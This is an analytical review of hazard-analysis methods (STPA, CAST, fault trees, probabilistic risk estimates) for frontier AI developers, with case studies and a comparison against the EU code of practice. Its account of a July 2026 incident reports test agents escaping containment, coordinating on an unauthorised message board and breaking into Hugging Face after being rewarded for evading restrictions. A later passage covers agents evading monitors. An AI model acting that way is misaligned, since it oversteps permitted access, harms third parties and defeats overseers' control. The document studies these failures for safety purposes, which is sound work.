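Simon Mylius makes the practical case for using STPA at AI companies in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. As a demonstration, Mylius applies STPA to safeguards around an AI research agent and finds human and organisational causes as well as technical ones, but does not claim that only STPA could have found them.

The most obvious objection for companies that release models every few months is that STPA takes too much time and staff. Mylius argues that a company can begin with a single threat and one or two people, who could learn the method within weeks if they already worked in system safety. Google's pilot needed only two part-time engineers. A company could also reuse much of the analysis, because a new model can often take its predecessor's place in the same control structure.

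That is probably true of the diagram but less true of the later steps, because when a command is dangerous depends on what the new model can do. The study by Carlucci and colleagues also suggests that the work could grow quickly. Seven commands led to about 250 loss scenarios, or roughly 36 per command. At the same rate, the 21 control relationships in their STECA model would lead to about 750, and people would have to check them all.

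Mylius's argument about traceability is stronger. When something changes, the company can follow STPA's links between loss scenarios, hazards and losses to find which conclusions it must reconsider. It could not easily do this with the notes from an expert workshop.

The same links can form the skeleton of a safety case, the type of assurance case that argues a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the late shutdown, the chain of claims might look like this:

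1. The company will not lose control of its codebase.
2. This holds because the agent cannot act faster than its overseers can respond.
3. This holds because a shutdown order always arrives in time.
4. This holds because a delayed alert cannot let a harmful change through.
5. The evidence is a test showing that changes wait until the monitor has reported.

If the company later lets some changes through without waiting, the evidence in step 5 is out of date, and so is every claim above it. A full safety case would have many such chains, one for each way the loss could happen.

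The chains are useful only if the analyst makes the right links. In the study by Carlucci and colleagues, someone looking up the hazard that the agent outpaces its overseers would not find the late shutdown, so a safety case built from that table would have a gap at step 3.

Mylius writes that developers cannot be highly confident in a safety case without a systematic method. This is reasonable, but Barrett and colleagues say they know of no technique, including STPA, that can guarantee analysts will find every hazard. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which asks whether STAMP applies to AI at all, warns that a more detailed analysis makes people more likely to mistake passing it for being safe. A developer under pressure to release a model could easily make this mistake.

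Mylius replies to the criticism that STPA is subjective by arguing that expert judgement may be the best option when data are scarce and a disaster would have no precedent. This is a fair defence against critics who want numbers that nobody has, but different analysts may still find different hazards. A company could reduce that problem by having two teams work separately and comparing their results, though this would roughly double the cost.

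### How developers look for hazards now

Mylius found that developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way to identify hazards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) similarly reports that Anthropic draws on commissioned research, outside experts, forecasters and conversations with other companies. According to the same document, OpenAI uses a structured risk assessment process.

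Nvidia has published a more formal method, although it said in 2025 that it was not developing frontier models. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) scores each hazard by multiplying its likelihood, its severity and how hard it is to detect or predict. This resembles the ranking that many teams add to an FMEA. Each factor has a maximum of 4, and the two highest possible scores are 64 and 48. In the paper's example, the risk that a model spreads disinformation falls from 49 to 5 after the company adds three safeguards. The formula cannot produce a score of 49, so the example gives little reason to trust the numbers.

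As of December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it uses STPA to decide how to train or release its models. Google comes closest, having used STPA to analyze infrastructure and established products. No developer appears to have replied publicly to Mylius, Barrett and colleagues or Carlucci and colleagues either. This silence is hard to interpret because a company could be using STPA internally, or could have tried it and found it unhelpful.

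### What company records could settle

The studies of AI companies are not independent of one another. Sean Fillingham co-wrote the papers by Barrett and colleagues and by Carlucci and colleagues, and both groups thank Mylius for advice. All of them favour STPA or related methods, so their agreement counts for less than if they had reached it separately.

Carlucci and colleagues used language models to propose and group the loss scenarios, help analyse the documents for STECA, and suggest patterns for FRAM. They reviewed the output, but acknowledge that the models' suggestions can skew which possibilities people consider. They describe the scenarios and patterns as candidates, not a complete list.

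The study does not rank its findings by severity. The stated reason is that there was no data on how often problems occur, so a ranking would have looked more precise than it was. This is honest, but it makes the study less useful to a manager who has time to fix three problems and not fifty. Failing to name who reports incidents could be a small omission in a document, while having nobody with the authority to pause a model could be disastrous.

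A senior manager at a company could probably settle some of these questions within a day, such as who may pause a model and who reports incidents. To find out whether safeguards are weakening, the company would need records over time. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking how long it takes to act on an alert, how much agent-written code each reviewer has to handle, and how many permission exceptions exist and how old they are. They would have the company publish summaries and give the full figures to an auditor in confidence, since some details could help an attacker.

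Mylius proposes a pilot that would also test STPA. A company would apply it to one threat, compare the results with what its existing process had found, and record the time spent and the severity of any new findings. Having a separate team draw a fault tree with the same information and in the same amount of time would add a comparison that all of these studies lack.

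## Accidents examined after the fact

The studies of AI companies relied on documents about how people are supposed to work. After an accident, logs, recordings and interviews provide better evidence of what people actually did. Leveson's method for studying accidents is CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). It uses the same kind of control structure as STPA, but the analyst starts from a loss that has happened and asks why the controls did not prevent it.

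### What CAST asks

Investigators who look for a root cause tend to stop at the event that seems to have set off the others, often somebody's mistake. Lecture notes on system safety from MIT OpenCourseWare call human error "a symptom, not a cause". If a tired nurse misreads a label, another tired nurse may do the same unless the hospital changes the label or the shifts. A CAST analyst asks what each controller was responsible for, what it did, what it knew and why its decision made sense at the time.

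*Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) tries the method on an algorithm that used risk scores to choose patients for an intensive care-management programme. Patients above the 97th percentile joined automatically, and doctors assessed those above the 55th. Black patients in the programme were much sicker than white patients with the same score, which suggested that the algorithm was missing other Black patients who needed care.

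CAST has five steps. Walsh and Schulker gathered the basic facts, drew the control structure, examined each controller's part in the loss, looked for flaws in the structure as a whole, and recommended changes. The third step produced these answers:

| Controller | Part in the loss | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Trained the model to predict insurance costs as a stand-in for medical need | Knew little about the medical and social context; had no better measure |
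| Administrators | Approved the model | Could not see how it worked |
| Doctors | Did not enrol patients whom the model had missed | Trusted the model; showed a similar bias themselves |

Some groups use less medical care than they need, so their costs understate how ill they are. A search for a root cause could stop there and recommend a different measure of illness. The fourth step also shows that none of the three controllers received feedback on how the model performed in use. Without that feedback, the hospital would still be slow to notice the next error, even with a new measure. Walsh and Schulker also point out that asking doctors to check the model's decisions would help only if the doctors did not share its bias.

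The case comes from a public database of AI incidents, and the paper reports no interviews, so some of the reasons it gives may be guesses. The paper also classifies 100 incidents from the database into seven types of loss and 14 types of hazard, none specific to AI. If this holds more widely, analysts can borrow much of the first step of STPA from older industries, and AI makes more difference to the later steps.

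### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The operator in the driver's seat was looking down at her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, concluded in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), that the probable cause was the operator's inattention. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective supervision of operators, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

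The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her. According to Fortune (2019), its design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. *Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the software discarded her earlier movements each time the classification changed, so it did not recognise that she was walking into the car's path. It identified the danger just over a second before impact.

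Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour, as Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* explains. Volvo's own collision avoidance system was also inactive, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. A rough calculation shows how much this mattered. At 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, the car would cover about 21.5 metres in 1.2 seconds. If it had braked at once, losing 7 metres per second of speed every second, its speed at impact would have been

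√(17.9² − 2 × 7 × 21.5) ≈ 4.4 metres per second, or about 10 mph.

The actual speed was 39 mph. The 10 mph estimate is optimistic because brakes take a moment to work, but even late braking could have made the crash much less severe.

A fault tree of the car could include a good deal of this. Under "car hits pedestrian", an AND gate would join three events: the software does not predict her path, emergency braking is off and the operator does not react. The remaining causes lie further from the car:

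| Cause | In a fault tree of the car? | What a wider boundary adds |
|---|---|---|
| Software did not predict her path | Yes | Why nobody required it to handle people outside crosswalks |
| Emergency braking was off | Yes | Uber's reason, and its reliance on the operator instead |
| Operator was looking away | Yes | Complacency and weak supervision |
| One operator instead of two | Only if the analyst compares it with a tree for two operators | Who approved the change and what they thought the second person was for |
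| Uber's safety management | No | How the company assessed risks and checked on its operators |
| Arizona's oversight | No | What the state asked of companies before they tested |

Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one in late 2017. In a fault tree, the second operator is an extra barrier. If each operator missed 1 danger in 10, independently of the other, both would miss 1 in 100. But a person may be less likely to look at a phone when a colleague is in the next seat, so the first operator would miss fewer dangers. An analyst who assumed a fixed miss rate would overlook this effect.

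Uber's decision to leave emergency braking off was defensible only if the operator was watching the road, and relying on one operator required good supervision. The NTSB found that Uber could review recordings of its operators but rarely did, and that removing the second operator made this weakness worse. A CAST analyst would therefore ask whether the people who disabled the braking knew how little Uber supervised its operators, and whether those who removed the second operator knew the braking was off.

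Arizona's governor had attracted the industry by boasting about light regulation, according to Planetizen's *Failure of Automated Driving Technology Blamed for First Pedestrian Fatality*. The NTSB later recommended that states review a company's plans before giving it a permit for test vehicles. A letter from NHTSA (2020), the federal road safety regulator, records a further recommendation on what NHTSA should require of companies that test such vehicles.

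The NTSB appears to have reached these organisational findings without STAMP, so they do not count as a success for it. Stanton (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, did apply CAST to the crash, along with seven other methods, including fault trees, bow-ties and FRAM. The work was part of a UK government-funded project to improve road crash investigations. Stanton argues that fault trees and bow-ties tend to direct attention to faulty parts and human error. But two of the other methods, AcciMap and HFACS, cover decisions at several levels of an organisation, as STAMP does. Investigators who want to include managers and regulators therefore have alternatives to CAST.

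### The July 2026 OpenAI incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody appears to have published a STAMP or CAST analysis of the incident. The reading below is an illustration based on OpenAI's account and news reports. The closest published study, *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026), compares the incident with similar ones at Anthropic and Google and concludes that OpenAI detected warning signs but did not escalate them decisively.

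The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents using the internet without permission | The leaders who handle the July outage do not learn how significant this is |
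| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, which staff trace to the agents | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage | The security team makes repairs, and evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None from OpenAI |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's data |
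| 19–20 July | An alert flags unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigates, begins stopping the evaluations and finds that its own agents were responsible |

By these dates, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to realise that it was responsible. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that at least a week passed between the first signs of trouble and that realisation. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. Some of the feedback came from the victim, Hugging Face. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

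The delay before the break-in may matter more. The first sighting came more than six weeks before the break-in, and the June alert came two weeks before it. OpenAI already had feedback, but the people who received it either did not stop the agents or did not pass on what they knew.

A CAST analyst would ask why the on-call staff let the evaluation run. OpenAI has not explained this in detail. One possible reason is that a test of hacking skills is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack, so an alert during the test is easy to discount. The leaders who dealt with the July outage had a different problem, which in STAMP's terms was an incorrect process model. They did not know how much the agents were communicating, so they could repair the damaged service without recognising the behaviour that had damaged it.

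OpenAI also had less feedback from these tests than from much of its other work. It monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's head, told Fortune (2026) that analysing agents' logs sounded like "101 of agent monitoring". But doing so by hand would have been hard. Reuters' sources said OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once and staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

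Training may have made the behaviour worse. Axios reports that agents were sometimes rewarded after getting around restrictions in their environment, which would have encouraged them to do so again. An analyst drawing a fault tree has to break feedback loops like this one.

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the responders traced the alert to real activity by the agents, so under this rule they should have paused the test if the alert counted as one of the most severe. OpenAI would still need a rule for deciding severity that works during a hacking test.

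The public evidence is weakest on OpenAI as an organisation. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their report is mainly about how the agents collaborated, so most of what outsiders know about the warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI. The NTSB, by contrast, investigated the Tempe crash independently of Uber and examined how the company managed safety. More may emerge about OpenAI, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and other states have asked it to preserve documents.

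### Explaining an accident and foreseeing it

Both cases are good evidence that organisational causes are real. OpenAI says that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early warnings contributed to the incident, and a company has little reason to invent such a fault. The cases are much weaker evidence for STPA, because an analyst who already knows what happened can make almost any method produce the right answer.

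In December 2025, a power cut and a loss of wireless communication in San Francisco left Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections, blocking traffic. *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control Of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Pimentel and Guska, 2026) later applied STPA to such fleets. Its loss scenarios include a power outage, a wireless outage and immobilised vehicles. The analysis may help prevent a repeat, but because it was done after the standstill, it cannot show that STPA would have predicted it.

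Companies' claims about their fixes have the same weakness. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and begun to brake more than four seconds before impact. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it also says that it used hindsight during its investigation to make its monitoring better at detecting the types of behaviour involved. If the current monitors include those improvements, the incident is no longer a fair test of them.

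A fair test of STPA needs an analysis finished before the accident. The strongest case is the 2014 analysis of a Rolls-Royce engine control system, which identified flaws of the kind that later shut down both engines of aircraft in service, although this account comes from one of STPA's developers. For AI companies, the nearest equivalent is the study by Carlucci and colleagues. A month before the incident became public, it described a shutdown that comes too late and found no named controller for the decision to pause or restrict a model. OpenAI's promise to clarify who can stop a run fits the second finding well.

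A match like this is less impressive than it looks, because a long list of general scenarios will fit most incidents somewhere. Carlucci and colleagues ended up with 35. Suppose that each has a 1 in 10 chance of resembling some part of any given incident, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them fits is

1 − 0.9^35 ≈ 0.97, or about 97%.

Counting what an analysis missed is therefore important too. The OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately but shared discoveries and divided up the work. According to Forlini, METR and Redwood Research identified about 1,200 agents that used the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Barrett and colleagues had explicitly excluded interactions between separate AI systems from their table of causes.

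Other methods also produced warnings. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran exercises in which participants responded to a loss of control at a fictional frontier developer. According to the institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. The participants found roughly the same weakness that OpenAI later reported, without using a control structure.

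Developers could provide better evidence by giving an auditor a dated list of loss scenarios before each major evaluation. After an incident, judges who had not written the list could record which scenarios came true, which causes were missing from the list, and whether the company had acted on the relevant warning. If OpenAI had had such a list in May, the judges could also have checked whether a written scenario changed how on-call staff handled the alert in June.

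## Risk estimates and the European duty to model risk

A dated list of loss scenarios would record what a company had foreseen, but managers could not tell from it how much to spend on preventing each one, because STPA does not estimate how likely the scenarios are. This matters legally in Europe, where developers of the most advanced models must assess the risks they create. The EU's guide to doing so calls for estimates of probability as well as severity.

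### What a probability is good for

Suppose an AI agent makes a harmful change to its developer's software. The company avoids damage if a monitor detects the change, the alert reaches the safety team in time, and the team then stops the change. Suppose also that these steps succeed 90%, 60% and 80% of the time, and that each figure counts only the cases in which the earlier steps worked. The probability of damage is

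1 − 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.57, or 57%.

The company can afford one improvement. Improving the monitor to detect 99% of harmful changes would reduce the probability of damage to 52%, while holding back changes so that 95% of alerts arrive in time would reduce it to 32%. Both improvements address a weakness, so an analyst with only a list of loss scenarios would have no clear reason to prefer one.

Rough figures can still be useful. Holding back changes is the better choice unless more than about 86% of alerts already arrive in time, so a manager who knows only that the share is between 40% and 80% can decide to hold them back.

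Analysts also need likelihoods to rank hazards. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their findings about AI companies because they had no data on frequency. The air taxi team had more than 300 unsafe control actions and asked experts to score them on likelihood and other criteria before choosing which to pursue.

Probabilities also let a regulator set a limit on risk. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of aviation, where some requirements call for a probability of catastrophic failure below 1 in a billion per flight hour. Even a thorough list of scenarios can't show that a system meets such a limit. It is also hard to show this by calculation, since NASA's fault tree handbook treats results that small as a sign that the analyst has missed something.

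### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated how much more damage attackers could do with the help of AI. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and expressed all harm in dollars. For each kind of attack,

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

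Because the factors multiply, modest changes add up. If AI raised each of the four by 20%, the expected damage would roughly double.

To estimate each attack's probability of success, the researchers split it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics such as getting into a network, gaining extra privileges and moving to other machines. They kept the tactics whose failure would stop the attack, and estimated the chance of success at each step assuming the attacker had completed the one before. The product of these estimates is the probability that the whole attack succeeds. The steps do not have to be independent, because each estimate already assumes the earlier success.

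Murray and colleagues decided against attack trees because a detailed tree describes a single network, and they wanted results for a whole class of victims. There is also little data on individual networks.

They began with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help, using reports from police, government agencies, security companies and the media. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, they started from about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by others. Narrowing these down by size, target and method left about 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. They estimated that each group makes about 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500, and that about 10% of attempts succeed technically. That makes

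10 × 200 × 0.1 = 200 successful attacks a year.

Combining the two low figures would give about 8 attacks a year, and combining the two high figures would give 2,000.

The researchers then linked the baseline to AI through two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, with 40 tasks each. They picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each set. For each task, experts estimated how a factor, such as the number of attackers, would change if criminals had an AI model that could complete the task. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for the ransomware scenario. They gave their estimates separately, discussed them and then revised them, a procedure called the Delphi technique.

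This scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different security specialists. A human expert checked its answers for implausible figures. A simulation then repeatedly drew values from the estimates to produce a range for the total damage.

With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated damage exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and phishing by amateurs showed the largest increase. The estimates were higher still with an AI model that could complete every task in both test sets. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase across all scenarios. AI has advanced quickly since the study, so the October 2025 estimates are out of date.

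### How far to trust the figures

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, partly because the numbers depend on Claude's estimates. Claude and the human experts both assessed the ransomware scenario and largely agreed about probabilities, but Claude's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the experts' estimate of the increase in damage could be more than ten times Claude's. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

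In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the model implied that the AI of 2025 would reduce the damage. Claude's explanation was that unreliable tools could mislead skilled attackers. But part of the reduction came from the way Claude expressed uncertainty. The model calculates the average of a quantity as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

Suppose the baseline runs from 1 to 61, with 10 as the most likely value. The average is 17, because the small chance of a very high value raises it. If Claude keeps 10 as the most likely value but gives a range of 5 to 15, the average falls to 10, a drop of about 40%.

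The ransomware baseline also contains a doubtful step. The researchers treat an affiliate as a group of about ten people when they count attackers. But to estimate attempts, they take figures of about three to six successful attacks a year, most of which are per affiliate, and treat them as per person. Multiplying by ten people leads to 350 attempts per group. If the original figures already described groups, the result should be nearer 35. The effect on the final estimate of 200 is probably limited, because that estimate depends more on a separate calculation of how many attacks ten people could manage.

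A mistake like this is also a reason to publish numbers, because anyone who disagrees with the step can change it and recalculate. A verdict of "high risk" would have hidden the step. Murray and colleagues make the same argument and hope that experts will "pinpoint exactly where they disagree".

The model also assumes that attackers can use all of an AI model's dangerous abilities, whatever safeguards its developer has built, and that defenders do not improve. It cannot cover entirely new kinds of attack, which Murray and colleagues say would need a different approach. Cybercrime is one of the better-documented AI risks, but Touzet and colleagues point out that many victims keep breaches private, and that attackers change their methods so quickly that old data soon loses its value. An analyst estimating the chance that a company loses control of an AI agent would have far less evidence.

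### Why STPA leaves likelihoods out

An STPA analyst assumes the worst case, so serious possibilities stay on the list however unlikely they are. Leaving out likelihoods also reflects Leveson's view that nobody can produce meaningful failure rates for software.

Engineers can measure how long valves last before they wear out, but Leveson argues that most losses involving software come from wrong or incomplete requirements. These flaws are present from the start and cause harm only in circumstances the designers did not consider. To calculate how often those circumstances will arise, an analyst would have to know what they are, and could then usually correct the requirements instead.

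This argument is weaker for AI models than for conventional software. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so testers can measure how often it makes a particular mistake. But the measured rate applies only to situations like those in the test, and people use general-purpose models in many others.

Likelihoods are also a poor fit for organisational problems. Leveson distinguishes the events of an accident from the systemic factors behind them, such as complacency, pressure to produce and badly managed change. These factors are conditions that make many different accidents more likely, so a company can't sensibly give complacency a probability per year.

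Leveson proposes instead monitoring the assumptions on which a system's safety depends. Analysts record these assumptions during the hazard analysis, and the company regularly checks whether they still hold. At the Moerdijk chemical plant, a check for changes in the catalyst could have shown staff that their old safety tests no longer applied. The records that Carlucci and colleagues want AI companies to keep, such as reviewers' workloads, would serve the same purpose. Checks like these can show that risk is rising, but not whether it was acceptable to begin with.

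A more general worry is that a guess about an event that has never happened can look like a measurement. If a report puts the yearly chance of losing control of an agent at 0.3%, readers may forget that the figure comes from a few people's opinions. Managers may also neglect hazards that nobody could quantify. And a company under pressure to approve a finished design can easily adjust an opinion-based estimate until it falls below the limit.

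However, a company that releases a model without putting a number on its risk has still guessed that the risk is low enough. If the company writes its estimate down, others can at least challenge it.

### Broad bands and simpler methods

Wisakanto and colleagues accept much of the criticism of traditional methods but still want probabilities. They agree that fault trees can be inadequate for AI, partly because an AI system may fail in new ways. They propose estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and recording the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

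The analyst works through the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, the analyst asks what harm would become possible if that item reached its highest plausible level and the others stayed the same. The analyst then traces how the harm would come about and assigns it to a band. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately favour breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

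Broad bands show uncertainty better than exact figures, but they can become too broad to use. If a scenario has three steps and the band for each step covers a factor of ten, the combined range covers a factor of 1,000. A range this wide may be enough to separate the most serious risks from trivial ones, but probably not to choose between two good safeguards.

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, looked for methods that AI companies could borrow from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They chose ten and graded how strongly they recommended each. The Delphi technique and risk matrices, which rank risks by likelihood and consequence, were "strongly recommended", and bow-tie analysis was "recommended". STPA was only "encouraged", the mildest grade. They advised companies to start with bow-tie analysis, which is quicker to learn, and to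 use STPA for complex issues.

Koessler and Schuett thought that fault trees and event trees might be too simple on their own for catastrophic AI risks and left them off the list, so they were not favoring these methods over STPA. They also thought that companies should at least try to quantify risks, despite the difficulty. One of their reservations about STPA was that it had no standard procedure, but SAE J3307 has since provided one.

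### Putting STPA scenarios into a tree

The simplest way to combine the two approaches is to find the scenarios with STPA and then estimate their probabilities with a tree. The harmful change at the start of this section can serve as an example. With changes held back until alerts arrive, the calculation gave a 32% chance of damage. Suppose an STPA team then asks why a shutdown order might not come, and discovers that someone with the authority to give it is on duty only 70% of the time. The last step now succeeds in 56% of cases instead of 80%, and the probability of damage becomes

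1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.56 ≈ 0.52, or 52%.

More precise estimates of the original three figures would not have revealed this problem, but the team needed the calculation to know how much it mattered. Sandia's process and Singh's method are more developed combinations of this kind.

STPA could also help with one of the gaps in the cyber model. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that attackers get past an AI developer's safeguards. An STPA of those safeguards would give experts specific ways this could happen to consider, such as a reviewer approving a disguised request, though the experts would still have to estimate the probability themselves.

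Companies that distrust probabilities could replace likelihood in a risk matrix with vulnerability, as Koessler and Schuett suggest. Analysts rate vulnerability as high, medium or low according to how well the controls work, and Koessler and Schuett propose using bow-ties and STPA for this rating. A company could then rank its hazards without estimating how often they will occur, but it still could not show that a risk was below a numerical limit.

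None of these combinations deals well with an AI agent that works against its controls. The monitor in the example detects 90% of harmful changes, but an agent that learned how the monitor worked might evade it nearly every time. The company would need to test the monitor against agents trying to evade it, and treat the result as valid only until the agent or the monitor changes.

### What the European code requires

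The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those with large effects on society. According to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), these obligations came into force on 2 August 2025, and companies can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. Companies that do not sign the code must still obey the Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act allowed the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

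The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes commitments on safety and security. Companies that sign must follow a structured process to identify risks (Measure 2.1) and develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each one (Measure 2.2). They must model the risks with "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" (Measure 3.3) and estimate "the probability and severity of harm" (Measure 3.4). They must then define criteria for acceptable risk (Measure 4.1), and may go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable (Measure 4.2).

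These measures do not name STPA, fault trees or any other method of risk modelling. The table compares how well STPA and tree-based methods would meet them:

| Measure | STPA | Tree-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Identify risks | Good for failures of control; weaker for harms far outside the company | Need an event to start from |
| 2.2 Develop scenarios | Good; loss scenarios are its main product | Good for attacks with clear steps; weaker for gradual decline |
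| 3.3 Model the risk | Suitable, especially for people and organisations | Suitable, especially for misuse |
| 3.4 Estimate probability and severity | Not enough without a separate rating | Good if the input figures are credible |
| 4.1 Decide whether the risk is acceptable | Can identify safeguards the company needs | Can compare an estimate with a limit |

A company that used only STPA would not fully meet Measure 3.4, but it might not have to add much. The code accepts "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative" estimates, and one of its examples combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. An STPA team could therefore add a rating in words, which would probably satisfy the text of the measure but would do little to help a manager choose between two safeguards.

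Measure 4.1 gives numerical estimates a smaller role than Measure 3.4 might suggest. For the main risks, companies must set tiers based on what a model can do, and they may include risk estimates in those tiers. A company could carefully calculate a probability and then base its decision mostly on test scores. It would still have to explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and allow a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail.

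Parts of the code also suit STPA's strengths. Its safety chapter applies to models rather than whole AI systems, but assessments should take into account the software around a model where this is reasonably foreseeable. Companies must describe who is responsible for managing risk. Under Measure 7.2, they must also state the foreseeable conditions in which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. An STPA team that had recorded its assumptions, as Leveson recommends, would already have identified many of these conditions.

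### What developers' own frameworks say

Developers' published safety frameworks have mostly relied instead on what Murray and colleagues describe as "if-then" rules, under which a test result that shows a dangerous ability triggers extra safeguards. The rules are easy to follow, but they do not measure risk, so a company cannot tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. Wisakanto and colleagues add that the frameworks rely on a few broad categories and do too little to account for how different abilities and systems interact.

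Mylius found that the frameworks contain much less about how companies decide what to test for. Of the informal methods the frameworks mention, forecasting has had at least some practical use. Koessler and Schuett report that OpenAI consulted professional forecasters before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and that the forecasters predicted a delay would ease competitive pressure.

The code could produce better evidence about methods for identifying and modelling risks. A company that has signed the code must send the EU's AI Office a report before it puts a model on the market, describing how it identified risks and what its risk modelling found. The AI Office could use these reports to compare developers' methods. Other researchers could do so only if the companies or the AI Office published enough of them.
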